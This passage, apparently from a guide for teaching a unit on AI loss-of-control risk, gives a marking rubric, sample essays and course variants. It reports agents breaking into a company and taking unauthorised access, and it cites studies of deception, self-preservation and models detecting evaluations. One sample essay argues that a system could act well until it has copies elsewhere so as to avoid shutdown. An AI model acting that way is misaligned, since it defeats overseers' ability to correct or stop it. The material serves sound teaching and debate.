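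If 18 students in a class of 24 are worried, 18 will write the sceptical case. The class's average estimate may then fall even though no one has found new evidence. Students should do the assignment after the second poll, and whoever analyses the third poll should report the results for worried students and sceptics separately.

### Marking reasons

| What the marker looks for | Marks |
|---|---|
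| People who hold the opposing view would accept this version of it, and it includes their best argument | 6 |
| The follow-up answer fits that view and adds something | 3 |
| The student's own estimate follows from accurate facts and stated reasons | 5 |
| The student gives the best objection to their own view, and answers it or admits that they can't | 4 |
| The student gives a reasonable range and says what would change the estimate, and by how much | 2 |

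A fair unit gives students no credit for the size of their estimate or for guessing at opponents' motives. Lawfare argues that the Hugging Face break-in became an unplanned product demonstration of sorts for OpenAI. On the other side, oliviahelens suggests that people like the "normal technology" essay because they want it to be true. Both claims could be right without making AI any more or less likely to escape.

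A colleague with the opposite view should mark a sample of the essays. If worried students and sceptics get very different average marks, the teacher should reread some essays from each group to check for bias, though one group may have written better essays.

Here is a shortened answer from a worried student. The follow-up question was "Agents have already broken into a real company. Why doesn't that worry you more?"

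> *As a sceptic:* I put the chance below 1 per cent. Intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power. To stay out of control, it would need computers and electricity for years, and the people who supply them can stop. Companies are also slow to trust new technology where mistakes are dangerous, and every accident makes them slower. *Follow-up:* Those agents got out of a badly isolated test and didn't try to keep what they had taken. I'd worry if one had kept running for a month while its owners tried to remove it. *My own view:* I'd say 15 per cent, and anything from 3 to 40 seems reasonable. Developers can't reliably check a model's goals, and agents will take access nobody gave them if it helps with a task. The best objection is that people control the hardware. I think that protection will weaken as companies let AI run more of their systems, but this is a guess about business. If people still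 had to approve every important action in 2035, I'd go down to 5 per cent.

This one is from a sceptic, whose follow-up question was "Why can't the company just turn off its servers?"

> A worried person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. They would argue that we train AI by rewarding behaviour we can see, which can't distinguish a system that shares our aims from one that has learned to look as if it does, and that most aims a system might have are easier to achieve if nobody can switch it off. If asked why we couldn't just turn off the servers, they would reply that we'd only do that if we knew something was wrong, so a system that expected this would have a reason to behave well until it had copies elsewhere. My own estimate is 0.5 per cent, with a range from 0.05 to 4. I think AI will become very capable and will sometimes break rules, but lasting for years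 against governments that want it gone is much harder than breaking in somewhere for a few days. The best objection is that I'm judging future systems by present ones. I don't have a full answer to that, so my range goes up to 4. If an agent survived a serious attempt to remove it for a month, I'd raise my estimate to 5 per cent.

Both students would get 20 out of 20 for the full versions. Each student makes the other side's case in terms its supporters would accept, and admits a gap in their own argument.

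### A secondary school

School pupils could do a shorter version without the two long essays. They could start with the headline of Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) and discuss what would have to be true for it to be accurate, then compare it with a passage from the newsletter One Useful Thing, which says that the 2026 incidents show an agent can make a plan, adjust it and involve real people without being asked. The passage is clear enough for a 15-year-old and describes abilities without predicting disaster.

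For the ideological Turing test, each pupil could give three reasons for each side, as in Brand and colleagues' study. The poll could ask, "Out of 100 worlds like ours, in how many would AI escape human control?" Teachers should keep their own views private by default, since pupils have to attend and may give the teacher's view too much weight. The school should also tell pupils whom to talk to if the lesson frightens them.

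### A technical graduate class

Graduate students can examine the experiments themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. For each study, three of the researchers assessed whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so students shouldn't read it as "unlikely".

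The students could rate two of the studies themselves before seeing the published ratings. They could then try to explain a conflict between sources on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence on it "weakly implausible", but the International AI Safety Report says that models now regularly identify tests. They differ partly because Uuk and colleagues covered only systems released up to mid-2025 and worried that models might have memorised facts about themselves. Newer evidence favours the Safety Report. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

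Students should also know that three of the six researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a student could fairly suspect the review of favouring alarming results. The researchers say they probably included too many striking positive findings, but their conclusion is more convincing because it is cautious despite this.

Commenters on Barak's *Call for suggestions*, a post about planning the Harvard course, proposed two suitable assignments. One is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The other is a builder-breaker exercise, in which one student proposes a safety method and another looks for a way it could fail. A breaker can nearly always imagine some failure, so a third student should judge how likely that failure is.

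### A field-building course

In a field-building course, most participants may already be worried about AI catastrophe, and the organisers may influence who gets a job. An informed sceptic from outside should therefore choose the sceptical reading and help run the second session. Someone with no say over fellowships should collect the polls and mark the essays.

Organisers can easily find sceptics willing to speak. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ken Archer of Microsoft put the chance of artificial general intelligence at zero during a September panel. That is an extreme view, so organisers who invite somebody like Archer should also tell participants what less certain sceptics think.

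A commenter on Barak's post warned that many students would conclude that AGI was coming and want advice about their lives, and suggested a guide called *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. This would be a poor handout at the end of the unit because even its title presents only one side of the debate about timing. Organisers should save such advice for the separate careers session and invite an adviser who doesn't recruit for AI safety.

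### Evidence and judgement

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Telling students how expert opinion divides | Experiments on false balance, nearly all on other subjects |
| Having students argue both sides | Experiments on learning, many of them small and run by the method's developers |
| Asking a follow-up question in class | Judgement, prompted by how easily people faked 100 words |
| Comparing students' statements with genuine ones | One large study of other topics |
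| Polling again after four months | Evidence that some changes of opinion fade, but judgement about the date |
| Estimating the risk in two ways | Judgement |
| Using 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 2050 | Judgement |
| Giving the teacher's view last | Judgement, as no classroom experiment has tested disclosure |
| Keeping recruiters away from polls and marking | Judgement, supported by participants' accounts |

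Teachers who disagree with a judgement can change it. If several of them keep the same poll, they can combine their results and find out whether the change made any difference.
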